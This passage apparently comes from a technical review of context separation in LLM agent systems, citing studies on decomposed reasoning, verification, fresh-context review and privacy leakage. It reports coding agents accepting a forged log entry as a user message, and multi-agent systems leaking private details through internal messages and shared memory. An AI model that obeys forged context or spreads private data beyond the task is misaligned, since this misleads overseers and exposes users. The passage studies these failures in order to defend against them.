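The records may also be wrong because, as Li and colleagues point out, coding agents write their own logs. All three agents they tested accepted a forged entry as a message from the user when resuming a session. The program that records prompts and tool calls should therefore run where workers have no write access. Any new tool, model or cache setting can open a channel, so a builder can leave markers in the live system permanently and repeat the swap test after major changes.

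### Separate and shared contexts in 2023

A builder who finds a leak has to decide whether closing it is worth the extra calls. In 2023, two papers compared separate and shared contexts directly. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model with the same base as Claude 1.3:

| Method | Right answers | Drop when the user suggests a wrong answer | Answers that change after someone adds a mistake to the reasoning |
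|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 33.6% |

The last column indicates whether the model uses the reasoning it writes. Most of the improvement in that column came from asking sub-questions, and answering them in separate contexts added only five points. The model's resistance to the user's suggestion did come from the separation, but it was incomplete because the final call still saw the suggestion in the original question. Separation also lowered accuracy by about four points, perhaps partly because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own.

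Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had Llama 65B draft an answer, write questions to check it, answer those questions and revise the draft. In the joint version, the model could see the draft while answering the questions. In the two-step version, it saw all the questions but not the draft, and in the factored version it answered each question in a separate prompt. When the model listed members of a Wikipedia category, 15% of the items were right in the joint version, 21% in the two-step version and 22% in the factored version. On an easier set of lists, the figures were 29%, 36% and 32%.

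Hiding the draft therefore helped, but hiding the questions from each other made little consistent difference. For biographies, the factored version raised a factual accuracy score from 60.8 to 63.7. Checking facts separately and then comparing the new answers with the draft in an extra call worked best, raising the score to 71.4. The extra call needed access to both the draft and the answers.

### Whether this still holds for newer models

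Mistakes that models can see still influence them. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave wrong drafts to models solving a number puzzle. Even when a model correctly identified the draft as wrong, its new attempt generally resembled the draft. Nemotron models were better at ignoring the draft, so this weakness isn't universal.

The advantage of a fresh context for reviewing work is smaller than the 2023 results might suggest. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The score combines how many errors a review finds with how many of its findings are right:

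| Review | Score |
|---|---|
| New session that sees only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Session that produced the work | 27.1% |
| New session that also sees the original request | 23.8% |
| Second review in the session that produced the work | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. Song excluded one set of reviews because its records looked unreliable, and including it would have made every difference from the first row significant. The benefit over a single review in the old session is therefore uncertain.

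A fresh context can't remove what two calls to the same model have in common. Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), found that two fresh reviews by Claude caught 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a separate checker can help even if it uses the same model, because it can compare several attempts, concentrate on one claim and look up a source for it. A builder gets these benefits by giving the checker a narrower task and new evidence, not just by hiding the old conversation.

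Dividing work among agents keeps information apart only if the messages between them are also limited. In the *AgentLeak* tests, a typical task involved 29 private details, of which the agents needed only three. El Yagoubi and colleagues found unnecessary private details in 43.2% of final answers from single agents and 27.2% of those from groups. But such details appeared in the groups' internal messages in 68.8% of runs and in their shared memory in 46.7%. Checking only the final answers would have missed a leak in about 42% of all runs. Much of this information travelled through declared channels, so a swap test that held the messages fixed would not have counted it. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, and today's rates may be quite different.

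The tests by Mao and colleagues show how fast such rates can change. With Hermes, GPT-5.5 relied on the user's earlier claim in 70.8% of cases on average, while its successor GPT-6-Sol did so in 15.2%. But a saved note still more than doubled the failure rate among the newer generations of models. The 2023 finding that visible text biases later answers therefore still holds, but the old percentages can't be used to estimate how often this happens in a system built today.
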